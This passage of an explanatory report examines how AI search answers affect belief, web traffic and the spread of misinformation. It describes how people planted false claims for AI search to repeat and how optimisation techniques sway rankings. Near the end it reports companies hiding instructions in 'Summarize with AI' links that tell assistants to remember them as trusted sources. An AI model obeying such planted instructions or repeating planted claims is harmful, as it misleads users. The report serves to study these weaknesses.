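One reason may be that a survey asks about a tool in general, which can remind people of its well-known errors, while an experiment shows them a single plausible answer with no obvious error. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims it had written.

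Surveys can still help identify who is at risk. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept wrong answers. But trust may be a weak predictor of other behaviour. Li and Aral report that participants who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, but one extra point of trust was associated with only about one second less per page. Differences in trust accounted for roughly a thousandth of the variation in time.

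### Rejecting answers that are right

People also make mistakes by distrusting correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected about a third of the correct answers they saw without an explanation or sources. Explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers by even more, so overall accuracy was slightly higher.

People who overrule a model don't always improve on its answer. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so even a model that was right only about half the time was more accurate than their own judgement.

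Scepticism can also lead people to reject correct answers. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. When participants rated a question one standard deviation harder than average, their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 85% lower, but their odds of accepting a right one were also 79% lower. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just rejected the chatbot's answer.

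Knowing more about chatbots seemed to help people be sceptical at the right times. Participants who were more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. They did not check answers more often than other participants, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

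## How often do people open the sources?

In everyday searching, people rarely open the pages that an AI Overview cites. In Pew Research Center's browsing records from March 2025, people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to results pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

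The 1% figure is probably too low. Pew inferred clicks by checking whether the next web address each person visited matched a link on the results page, using links it collected when it reran the searches in April. If Google had changed the cited sources by then, Pew would have missed some clicks. It also collected only the first three sources in each overview. Even if the true figure were five times as high, people would have opened a source only 5% of the time.

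Readers rarely opened citations even before AI search existed. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) found that people clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views over four weeks in spring 2019. They clicked more often on short, low-quality articles than on long, good ones, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said. By this standard, 1% is not unusual, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors can check an article's sources for readers, while nobody edits an AI overview before it appears.

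### What people say they do

People report far more clicking than their browsing records show. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. If that 33% had clicked links in just a quarter of the answers they saw, the overall click rate would have been about 8%. People may overreport because they remember the few times they clicked, or because they want to appear careful.

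Marketing surveys also give conflicting results. *How Are Google Users Changing Their Search Behavior With AI?* (McCormick, 2025) cites an NP Digital survey in which 44% of people said they often or always click a link after reading an overview. In a survey by the marketing firm Exploding Topics, described in *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025), only 18.6% said they always or usually click through to the sources. The popular claim that only 8% of people always check the sources of AI answers comes from the same Exploding Topics survey. That figure is based on what about 1,000 web users said they do, not on observations of how often they check.

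Only 4% of people regularly click through from chatbots to original sources. According to The Decoder, this is a share of everyone in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots. About 10% of people get news from chatbots each week, and 42% of chatbot users say they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. The 4% and 42% figures are consistent, since 42% of 10% is about 4%.

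Among chatbot users who click through to sources, 44% say they do so to verify facts, which means many click for other reasons, such as wanting more detail.

### Do overviews make people click less?

Pew's comparison cannot show whether overviews affect how often people open pages, because the searches with overviews differed from those without. Overviews appear mostly on questions. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may not need to open a page even without a summary, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website.

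In the Pew research, Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for each search's length and grammatical form, and for some people clicking more than others. The odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. But two questions of the same length can require very different amounts of reading, so the researchers make no causal claim. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

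An experiment can avoid the problem by removing overviews at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every overview and moved the other results up. The comparison group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

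PPC Land reports the results of the study's June 2026 revision. When Google produced an overview, people who could see it made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose overviews were hidden, so overviews cut clicks by about 40%. They also raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to an outside website, known as zero-click searches, from 54% to 73%. The first version of the study gave slightly smaller effects, a 38% fall in clicks and a 33% rise in zero-click searches, and other researchers still quote those figures. When Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension had no other effect on their behaviour.

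The 40% reduction applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 41% of searches in the experiment. Across all searches, the reduction was about a fifth.

Almost the entire drop in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed the great majority of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. Google chose the positions, though, so the lower overviews may have appeared on searches where people would have clicked anyway. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks.

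Links inside the overviews did little to make up for the loss. Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8% of all clicks. If they mean all clicks from pages with an overview, that is about three clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still rare.

Overviews reduced clicking more among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable using AI tools. The reduction did not differ significantly between people who said they trusted AI information and the rest.

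At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated Google the same, about 4 out of 5, for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that the company's data show people are happier with AI in search. The equal ratings are hard to reconcile with that claim, but the survey asked about Google in general, and few people would remember saving a few seconds on a particular search. The ratings also don't measure whether people came away with correct information.

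Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode for every search. These people made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual, and were much less satisfied. Many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is weaker.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied how AI overviews affect the number of people who visit a website. Google made overviews standard in US search in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. The researchers compared search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions of the same articles, then did the same for French. From May to December 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. They estimate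 the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Xu and colleagues cite the same study's earlier estimate of a fall of about 15%, which the October 2026 revision replaces. The new estimate is much smaller than the 40% in the experiment, partly because it includes people who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits would have dropped by about 13%, but overviews also reached some other countries later in 2024.

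This evidence is less secure than the experiment because it assumes that search visits in the different languages would have risen and fallen together without overviews. The researchers calculate that the result would no longer be statistically clear if visits had diverged after May for other reasons by more than about 35% to 40% of the largest shift in the months before. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, but the researchers treat this only as support for the direction of the effect because the Japanese edition has a very different audience.

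### What a missing click means

In early 2026, as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a click to an outside website, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Many of those searchers probably found what they needed. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the results page has already met the person's need, for example by showing what a dollar is worth in pounds.

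Li and colleagues at Google examined samples of US searches that people had abandoned without clicking a result. They judged that a good results page could have met the need in up to 32% of those searches on computers and up to 55% on phones. But they had only the search logs, so they did not know what each person had wanted or whether that person had found it.

For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Microsoft researchers Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to watch video recordings of whole search sessions. The judges rated 53% of searches without a click as successful and 6.5% of searches with a click as unsuccessful. The researchers chose to include extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these rates don't represent ordinary searching. They also built software to predict the judges' ratings from scrolling, time on the page and rephrased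 queries, but it was right only 68% of the time for searches without a click.

Even a perfect prediction of these ratings would not show who had been misinformed. The judges inferred success from behaviour, and people behave much the same whether the answer they believe is right or wrong. Someone who read in an overview that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 would probably have left as satisfied as someone who read the correct year, 1986.

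In the experiment, of every 100 searches that showed an overview, about 19 became zero-click searches because of it. If 9% of overviews were wrong, as in the test on difficult factual questions, then roughly speaking, fewer than two of those 19 searches would have left the user with an unchecked wrong answer, while at least 17 would have saved the user a click. This assumes that people are no more likely to click when the overview is wrong, which fits the earlier finding that people checked right and wrong chatbot answers about equally often. The harm may be even smaller, because the page they would have opened could have contained the same mistake.

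### Could lost visits make future answers worse?

Even a correct AI answer could do harm in the long run if people read it instead of visiting its source. AI search relies on pages written by other people, many of whom depend on visits for their income. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited. If fewer people visit, publishers earn less and may publish fewer pages or check them less carefully. AI answers would then draw on poorer material, and more topics would become data voids.

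The experiment provides good evidence that overviews keep readers away, but it is less clear how much traffic publishers have lost overall. The Nation's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* cites a finding by the analytics company Chartbeat that Google traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025. AI may not be the only cause. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that a British study for the publishers' trade body AOP found an average fall in referral traffic of only 7.1%.

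Google disputes that clicks have fallen dramatically. Reid said that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year and that the average click had become more valuable, but she gave no figures. News sites could still be losing visitors, because Reid also said people are moving to other kinds of site, such as forums and video sites.

The experiment found no sign of more valuable clicks. People spent about as long on the websites they opened, and left them quickly about as often, whether or not they saw overviews. Reid also argues that AI leads people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches when overviews were hidden, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 12% rise, so they can't rule out Reid's argument.

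UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, though overviews existed for only the last of those three years. Xu and colleagues mention that the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. These cases show how much some publishers depend on search, but not how much reporting or writing has disappeared because of overviews.

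Wikipedia's volunteers may write less if fewer people read their work. The evidence for this is weak so far, and it concerns ChatGPT rather than search overviews. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared popular, recently created articles in the year before and the year after ChatGPT launched. Articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than others, but there was less evidence that editing fell. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors for most languages.

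Results for other sites have been mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, after ChatGPT's launch. They also cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, possibly because the overviews link to Reddit so often.

Nobody has yet shown that lost traffic makes AI answers less accurate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not try to estimate this effect. Aral and colleagues warn that the businesses that produce knowledge could collapse, and they call for more causal research. Google's score on difficult factual questions rose between October 2025 and February 2026, but that test covered only settled facts. Any damage would probably appear first in answers about new or local events, because those answers depend on paid reporting.

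## Does a false answer spread beyond the person who asked?

A false answer can travel beyond the person who asked for it in three ways. That person may repeat it to someone else, a writer may copy it into an article or paper, or a website may publish it where a later AI search will find it. In principle, the amount of spread is a simple product:

False answers passed on = answers given × share that are wrong × share of those accepted × share of those passed on

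| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI answer | 14% to 18% | Queries that resemble everyday searching |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 9% | A test on difficult factual questions |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | About 80% | A laboratory experiment with puzzles |
| Share passed on | Unknown | Experiments that ask what people would share |

Multiplying these figures would not produce a reliable total, because two sets of assumptions, neither unreasonable, can give totals that differ by a factor of more than 50. Google handles about 571 million searches an hour. If 18% of them produce an AI answer, 9% of those answers are wrong, people accept 80% of the wrong ones, and one in ten of those people passes the error on, about 740,000 errors are passed on every hour. If instead 13.7% of searches produce an AI answer, 3% of those answers are wrong, people accept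 58% of the wrong ones (as they did when accuracy earned them a bonus), and one in a hundred of those people passes the error on, the total is about 14,000.

The factors also depend on each other. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 2% of answers wrong and people accepting 20% of the errors, while the other half are obscure, with 16% wrong and 80% accepted. One study covering both kinds would report an error rate of 9%, and another might report an acceptance rate of 50%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 4.5% of answers mislead someone, but the true figure is 6.6%, because people accept errors more often on the questions where errors are more common.

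The last factor is the hardest to estimate. One person might repeat a false answer to a neighbour while another repeats it in a medical journal, so a few unusual cases could account for most of the spread.

### Telling other people

Most evidence on this question concerns what people say they would share. Li and Aral found that links made people slightly more willing to share an AI answer with a friend. They cite research showing that stated willingness corresponds closely to actual sharing online.

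However, believing a false claim does not always make people want to repeat it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,272 Americans to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, write a mock social media post about it and say how likely they would be to share the post. Each person then talked to one of four AI models, which the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and wrote another post.

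Three of the four models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points out of 100 when arguing for it. (The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against it despite its instructions.) But with each of those three, the share of people willing to publish a supportive post rose by less than nine percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Arguing against the theory had a much larger effect, lowering the share willing to post in support by 24 points and raising the share willing to post against it by 22 across all four models.

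People may hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in public because it could embarrass them, but they have less reason to hesitate over repeating an ordinary error. The dog owner who reads that a weedkiller is safe once dry might well tell her neighbour, probably thinking of it as helpful advice. The experiment may therefore underestimate how readily people repeat everyday mistakes.

### The invented disease

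In early 2024 a team at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, invented a disease called bixonimania. It supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, and supposedly came from the blue light of screens. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how a few words on the web can end up in a chatbot's answers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

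The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section described the 50 patients as made up. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

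In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease, and chatbots often go along with a false premise. Others were replies to descriptions of symptoms alone. In those cases, Osmanovic Thunström says, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

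She had built the test around training data, but the chatbots probably found at least some of the pages by searching the web. The first blog post appeared in mid-March, the result followed within a month, and companies rarely retrain and release a model that quickly. The team had created a data void and filled it with their own pages, and there were no other pages about bixonimania to contradict them.

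The disease then reached a medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones 3.1 hours. The article offers the hoax disease, bixonimania, as a possible explanation for this pattern, describing it as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and adding that research on the mechanism is under way.

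The journal Cureus withdrew the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, as grounds for the retraction and records that the authors disagree.

A chatbot may not have caused the citation. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check, a fact-checking network, that the authors "probably asked AI" for rare conditions to include and did not read the paper it suggested, but she was guessing. The retraction notice does not mention AI, and the authors could have found the preprint through an ordinary search. Either way, evidently the authors did not read it closely and the reviewers did not check it.

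Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the journal article made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, since most models in earlier experiments preferred institutional sources to private individuals, but she does not compare chatbot answers from before and after the article appeared. The case shows that even an obvious joke can pass from the web to chatbots and into a scientific paper, but not how often less obvious errors do so.

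### Websites that cite each other

A claim can appear to have several independent sources when all of them copied it from each other. This is called circular citation, and AI can speed it up by writing the copies.

In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray gives an example from her own field, search engine optimisation (helping websites rank higher in search results). In 2025 she asked Perplexity for the latest news, and the answer described a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system that September. Google had made no such update. Perplexity cited articles from two marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray judged the articles to be AI-written. ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews also described the update as real, and were still doing so months later.

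Ray's working theory is that an AI-written article invents a detail, websites that publish automatically copy it, and AI search then treats the copies as confirmation. The last step fits the experiment in which models switched away from a government source once a rival claim appeared twice. But Ray did not establish which page came first or who copied whom. The websites may have copied each other without any of them consulting an AI answer, in which case the errors passed from the web to AI search but not back.

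Ray's own test suggests that AI search may repeat a false claim even when only one site makes it. In January 2026 she published an AI-generated article about another non-existent update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours an AI Overview repeated the story, although no other site had made the claim. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Other websites then repeated the story automatically and people began contacting Ray about it, so she deleted the article.

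Search marketing is probably an unusually bad case. Its writers know how to get pages noticed, and many of them compete to be first to cover every rumour about Google. During a genuine update in March 2026, Ray found AI-generated articles that announced the "winners and losers" before the update had finished, without naming any website that had won or lost. Ray is a consultant in this industry, so she is well placed to spot such errors, but little can be inferred from her experience about how common they are in history or medicine.

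Whether an error dies out or keeps spreading depends on *r*, the average number of new false pages that each false page leads to. If *r* is below 1, one false page eventually becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) pages, including the original. An *r* of 0.5 gives two pages and an *r* of 0.9 gives ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the error keeps spreading until something stops it. If the four pages that the bixonimania team planted led only to the journal article, *r* was 0.25, and the error would soon have faded. The marketing blogs may have had a much higher *r*, because automated copying takes almost no effort. To measure *r*, researchers would need to record when each page appeared and where its author got the claim.

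### Private answers and public posts

False stories on social media spread from person to person. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* quotes research that found misinformation spreading farther and faster than the truth, so it reaches many people before a correction does. A false AI answer can reach a large audience without being shared, because a search engine can give the same answer to thousands of people who never speak to each other.

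Google rewrites its overviews so often that it isn't clear how many people receive the same error. But a rewritten answer can still contain the old mistake, especially if the mistake comes from a page that the search keeps finding.

Other users can reply to a false post, and on X they can attach a public correction, but friends and fact-checkers can't object to a private AI answer they never see. Google's AI overviews about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza were exceptions. People found them funny enough to post online, and Google then changed its system. A mundane error, such as a wrong limit for a savings account, is less likely to be shared, so it could mislead people for much longer.

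Privacy also has some advantages, because a private answer doesn't collect likes or start an argument that draws more attention to it. If the company discovers the error, it can correct the answer for everyone who asks later, while nobody can recall a post that thousands of people have copied.

Hicham Yezza, a data scientist in the BBC's Responsible AI team, told SEE Check that if everyone gets news from a personal assistant, people will no longer share a common understanding of what has happened. On any one question, this concern is the opposite of the fear that a search engine will give everybody the same error. Which problem is bigger depends on how much answers differ between users, which researchers cannot learn by running queries from an automated crawler.

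### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Some then talked with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes on average. The researchers had instructed it to argue against the theory by responding to the reasons the person had given. The others talked to it about a neutral topic.

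In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the rest. More than a quarter of those who discussed it ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. The effect had not faded two months later. In the second experiment, belief fell by 19% among those who discussed their theory and by 3% among the others.

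*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Neither halving the length of the AI's responses nor warning people that it would try to persuade them made a clear difference. Each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so smaller differences are possible. But when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points out of 100, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version.

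In one version of a further experiment with GPT-5.2, people read a single message and could not reply, which is much closer to reading a search answer.

| What people received | Fall in belief (points out of 100) | Believers who ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation about their theory | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One message about their theory | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| A conversation about something else | 1.4 | 1.5% |

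The single message kept roughly four-fifths of the effect. It still had an advantage over an AI Overview, because the model's input included the person's reasons. Someone who types "chemtrails" into Google gives the model far less to respond to.

Other tests have had similar results, though the effect varies. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues worked with some of the same researchers on *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), tried the method on theories about Covid-19 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to AI, and by nearly twice as much when the researchers told them it was a human. On general topics, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that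 it made little difference whether people were told they were talking to AI or a human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, particularly on health.

In all these experiments, the researchers had told the AI which side to take. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue for a theory instead, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who had been unsure about it. When the AI argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, which was not significantly different in size. The researchers later had the AI correct its false claims, and belief fell below its starting level, but a person misled by a search answer usually gets no such correction.

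The benefit may also be limited to the claims people discuss. Rani, Danry and colleagues found in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026) that help from AI did not build a lasting ability to spot fake news.

### Ordinary search can mislead too

People who distrust AI answers might look through ordinary search results instead, but this can also leave them believing something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments before AI Overviews existed, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They showed Americans popular news articles that professional fact-checkers had judged false or misleading, and encouraged people to search online before deciding whether the articles were true. The table gives results from the first four experiments.

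| Articles | Comparison | Increase in people rating a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours old | Searchers and a separate group | 5.7 percentage points |
| Up to 48 hours old | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| The same articles, 3 to 6 months later | Same people before and after searching | 6.6 points |
| About Covid-19, up to 72 hours old | Same people before and after searching | 6.7 points |

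In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article from about 30% to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their minds the other way. People asked to judge something twice may change their answer for reasons other than the search, but that problem does not affect the first experiment, which had a similar result.

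Data voids are a likely cause. In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results and found that those shown lower-quality pages were more likely to believe the false article. Low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories and distinctive phrases, so anyone who searches for those phrases finds more copies. This circular citation was misleading people before AI could write the copies.

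Searching does not always increase belief in misinformation. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the internet than before. However, they had already rated the videos fairly low, and the study had no control group that did not search. The results may also differ from those for the news articles because more reliable pages were available on the videos' claims.

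### Does AI search leave the public better informed?

The net effect on public belief is an open question, and it could depend as much on who is asking as on how accurate the AI is. Suppose 100 people look up a rumour that 30 of them already believe. Assume that a correct AI answer changes the minds of 17% of believers, as the single message did, and that a false one convinces 80% of everyone else, in line with the puzzle experiment. The number of believers would fall if fewer than about 8% of the answers were false, and rise if more were.

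If 60 of the 100 already believed the rumour, the AI could be wrong about 24% of the time before it did more harm than good, because there would be more people to correct and fewer to mislead. These percentages come from very different experiments, so the thresholds are only illustrative. They also compare AI answers with no search. If ordinary search would have led a few more people to believe the rumour, AI could be wrong more often and still be the better choice.

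## When does an error turn into deliberate disinformation?

An error turns into disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive, but readers can rarely tell that intent from the text alone. For example, an AI search tool could find the false claim "The tap water in this town is unsafe to drink" online and repeat it whether the person who wrote it was mistaken or lying, and the person searching could not tell which.

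| Who wrote the sentence | Knew it was false? | Wanted people to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter who misread a test result | No | Yes |
| A resident joking about the taste | Yes | No |
| A company that sells water filters | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign government trying to discredit local officials | Yes | Yes |

Only the filter company and the foreign government are spreading disinformation. A harder case is a company that asks a language model for alarming facts about the water and publishes the answers unchecked. It doesn't know the claims are false, but it is still deceiving people by presenting guesses as measurements.

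Intent can also change as a claim spreads. The team that made up the disease bixonimania wanted to expose a weakness in AI systems, but the researchers who later cited it seem to have believed it was real. An error can become deliberate when a company learns that a flattering figure on its website is wrong and leaves it there.

### From an accident to a business

Google's AI told people to eat rocks by mistake, but the error showed that AI answers may repeat the little that has been published on a subject. Anyone who noticed this could publish a page for AI answers to repeat, and an organisation could do so daily across many websites. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who led the bixonimania experiment, told SEE Check that such manipulation "isn't hard", because a claim that appears often enough in the data becomes a fact.

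In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried planting a false claim for AI search tools to repeat, after the search consultant Lily Ray told him how common the practice was. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote an article on his own website about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

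Germain had chosen a very easy topic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article ranking herself first, the AI tool still named Germain champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make AI search more likely to repeat it.

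Other tests suggest that success is far from automatic. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a test in which researchers published articles on subjects with little competition and waited for AI search tools to cite them. The first citations took between 24 hours and more than five days. Articles on the researchers' own website were still uncited after a week, even when the researchers had posted 40 of them.

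Whether someone moves from noticing the weakness to exploiting it depends largely on what they expect to gain:

Expected gain = chance that AI answers repeat the claim × number of people who ask × share who act on it × value of each − cost of publishing

A search tool is most likely to repeat a claim when few other pages cover the subject, the tool finds new pages quickly, and its model gives little weight to who wrote them. More people act on the claim if they don't check it. Language models have also made publishing very cheap.

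Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI tool which water filter to buy, 1% of them buy the one it recommends, and each sale earns the manufacturer $20. A misleading page with a 5% chance of producing that recommendation would earn the manufacturer $10 on average. The manufacturer would lose money by paying a writer $100 for the page, but would make money by having a language model write it for ten cents. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the risk of getting caught. For a propagandist, the value is political and harder to express in dollars.

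### Does optimising for AI answers work?

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the pages, chosen at random, and compared GPT-3.5's answers before and after the change.

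"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" measured a page's share of an answer by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, giving earlier sentences more weight. The average page had 19.3% of the answer before any changes. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2%, which is the source of the paper's claim that GEO can increase visibility by 40%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with search terms, an old trick for ranking higher in ordinary search engines, lowered it to 17.7%.

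Pages near the bottom of the search results gained the most. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth page's share rose by 115% and the first page's fell by 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcome this as a way for small businesses to compete with large ones. But adding citations would also help a page that ranks low because it is unreliable.

Later results have been mixed. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same techniques on more than 1,900 queries, and most did little to make a model cite a page earlier. Moving the page up the model's list of documents worked much better. The gains also shrank as more pages used the same technique, since they can't all come first. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) likewise found that rewriting a page hardly changed its position, although adding a well-known brand's name seemed to help.

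A test on current products found much larger effects. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price. One kept its original description and reviews, and the researchers used five GEO methods to rewrite the others. They asked AI tools to rank the six. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

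| Version | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| Text with added statistics | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Text revised repeatedly after seeing how AI ranked it | 76.3% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 2.6% |

The table shows how often three of the six versions came first. The repeatedly revised text won easily on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, partly because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve it. Claude, which received the text directly instead of opening web pages, usually put that version last, so a trick that works on one model can backfire on another.

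The experiment probably exaggerates how much rewriting can help a real product. The six products were nearly identical, so the models had little except the wording to tell them apart, while real products differ in quality, price and reputation. The researchers also told the AI tools which pages to read, so the results don't show whether a search would have found those pages.

### Where promotion becomes deception

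A company deceives nobody by describing its product more clearly, even if it does so only to influence a language model. The description becomes deliberate disinformation when the company makes up evidence. In the test by Kong and colleagues, the instructions for adding statistics called for compelling numbers and allowed hypothetical ones. A checking program flagged all 80 of the resulting descriptions for numbers that the product's specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

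The most successful method rarely needed invented numbers, since the program flagged only one of its 80 descriptions. However, the program checked only numbers and ignored the customer reviews, which all five methods had also rewritten. On a real shopping site, this would mean attributing statements to customers that they never made.

Lists of the "best" products are more ambiguous. In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), such lists made up 35.7% of the articles and similar content that AI answers cited. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, about 44% of the time, cited a list by a company that ranked itself first. Someone who opens the company's website can see who wrote the list and allow for bias. In an AI answer, the same ranking can look like independent advice, even though the company never hid that it wrote the list.

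Other companies hide what they are doing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies in links to AI assistants, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the link produced a summary, but it also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.

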